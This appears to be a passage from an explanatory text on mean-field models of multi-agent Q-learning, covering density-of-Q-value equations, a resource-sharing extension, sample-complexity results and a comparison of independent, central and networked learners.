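Two fleets with the same histogram, (6, 3, 1), can behave differently if their vehicles have learned different things. Zone 1's expected next share is 0.55 if its vehicles have all learned to wait at the taxi rank, but 0.19 if they have all learned to cruise. The histogram must therefore also record what the vehicles have learned, just as it had to record low batteries. If all the agents use the same learning algorithm and each agent's state includes everything it has learned, the agents are exchangeable again, and the larger histogram is an exact state.

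The larger histogram is hard to use. With three zones and two actions, a vehicle that learns by Q-learning stores six values. If each value falls into one of ten intervals, there are three million combinations of zone and learned values. With exact values, almost every agent would have its own combination, so counting would save nothing over listing the agents. A neural network with thousands of parameters would create far more combinations. The approach becomes useful when the population is infinite and each agent has only a few values to learn.

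*Modelling the Dynamics of Multiagent Q-Learning in Repeated Symmetric Games* (Hu, Leung and Leung, 2019) studies such a case. The agents repeatedly play a simple game against randomly chosen opponents and have no physical state, so an agent's Q-values are its whole state. An agent picks action a with probability x(a), proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where a larger β means less exploration. It then moves Q(a) a fraction η of the way towards the payoff it received and leaves its other Q-values unchanged.

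In a large population, an agent effectively plays against the average policy x̄. If r(a, x̄) is the expected payoff, Q(a) changes at the average rate

v(a) = η x(a) ( r(a, x̄) − Q(a) )

The factor x(a) appears because an agent learns only about actions it takes. Let p(Q, t) be the density of agents with Q-values Q at time t. Hu and colleagues derive the equation

∂p/∂t = −Σₐ ∂/∂Q(a) [ p v(a) ], with x̄(a) = ∫ x(a) p(Q, t) dQ

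The equation treats the agents as a fluid flowing through the space of Q-values. The density at a point rises when more agents arrive than leave. Integrating over this density gives the average policy, which determines the payoffs and therefore the flow. The equation leaves out the random scatter caused by individual choices and opponents.

The average Q-values can't replace the density. Suppose β is 2 and every agent's Q-value for cooperating is 1 higher than its Q-value for defecting. Then 88% of the agents cooperate. If the difference is 0 for half the agents and 2 for the other half, the average is still 1, but only 74% cooperate.

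In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, when a share c of agents cooperates, the payoff is 4c − 1 for cooperating and 4c for defecting. If all Q-values start at 1, half the agents cooperate, so the payoff is 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. With η = 0.1, the average Q-value for defecting initially rises by 0.05 per step, and the average for cooperating stays the same. At the model's only resting point, every agent's Q-values equal the actual payoffs. These differ by 1, so about 12% of agents still cooperate, and this exploration keeps the population slightly away from the equilibrium of universal defection. All the agents have then learned the same values and share a policy again, so the density of Q-values matters most while they are still learning.

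Hu and colleagues compared the model with simulations of 1,000 agents in four kinds of game, averaging 100 runs for each setting. The model closely matched the agents' average Q-values and policies, whether each agent met 50 opponents per step or all 999 others. In a stag hunt, where agents do best if they all cooperate but risk getting nothing if others don't, different starting distributions of Q-values led to different patterns of behaviour.

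*An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) extends this approach to agents on a network who share a resource. Cooperation restores the resource, defection depletes it, and the resource level changes the payoffs. The model's state is therefore the density of Q-values and the resource level. When a richer resource makes cooperation more attractive, the outcome can depend on the agents' initial Q-values. Starting from the same level, the resource can recover if those values favour cooperation or run out if they favour defection.

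The model ignores who is connected to whom and assumes that an agent's neighbours act independently according to the population's average policy. It also uses that average policy, rather than the agent's own, to estimate how often an agent tries each action. This is cruder than Hu and colleagues' equation, which accounts for agents learning faster about actions they favour. Still, the typical error in the cooperation rate and resource level was only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it generally fell with larger populations and more neighbours per agent. In the main comparison, the model fitted least well on a network where agents are connected only to others nearby, probably because neighbours then behave more alike.

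### How well separate learners do

Tracking the density of Q-values describes how agents learn but doesn't guarantee that they reach an equilibrium. Yardim and colleagues summarise two 2023 results by Batuhan Yardim, Niao He and others on N agents that learn separately. In stationary games with regularisation and a contractive population operator, about ε⁻² samples are enough for the agents to get within ε of the regularised equilibrium. The same rate holds for games without physical states, such as choosing between two roads, if the rewards are monotone.

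Under these conditions, even the infinite model's exact equilibrium can have an exploitability of order 1/√N because the real population is finite. Training takes a number of samples roughly proportional to N to match this accuracy, and further training improves the guarantee little.

Benjamin and Abate tested separate learners on much larger problems, using neural networks. In two of their tasks, agents on a grid of 100 × 100 cells had to gather in one place or agree on a target. All the agents learned during one continuous run, without resets. The researchers compared three arrangements:

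- independent agents, which never communicated
- a central learner, which trained on one agent's experience and copied the result to everyone
- networked agents, which trained separately, estimated how well their new policies performed, and could adopt a neighbour's policy, with better-performing ones more likely to spread

The independent agents' rewards hardly improved in either task. The central learner improved somewhat at gathering but hardly at agreeing on a target. The networked agents did better than both in each task, even with only one round of communication per update.

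Benjamin and Abate prove that networked agents improve faster on average than the central learner if they all end up with the same policy and their performance estimates rank the policies correctly. This is because the networked agents favour the better of many random updates, while the central learner copies one agent's update regardless of its quality. A central learner that tested several updates and kept the best should have a similar advantage, so the result doesn't show that decentralisation itself is better.

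Exploitability didn't clearly distinguish the three arrangements. When agents are scattered over the grid, a single agent gains little by moving elsewhere, so exploitability is low even though everyone would be better off together. For this kind of task, the average reward is a more useful measure of what the agents have learned.
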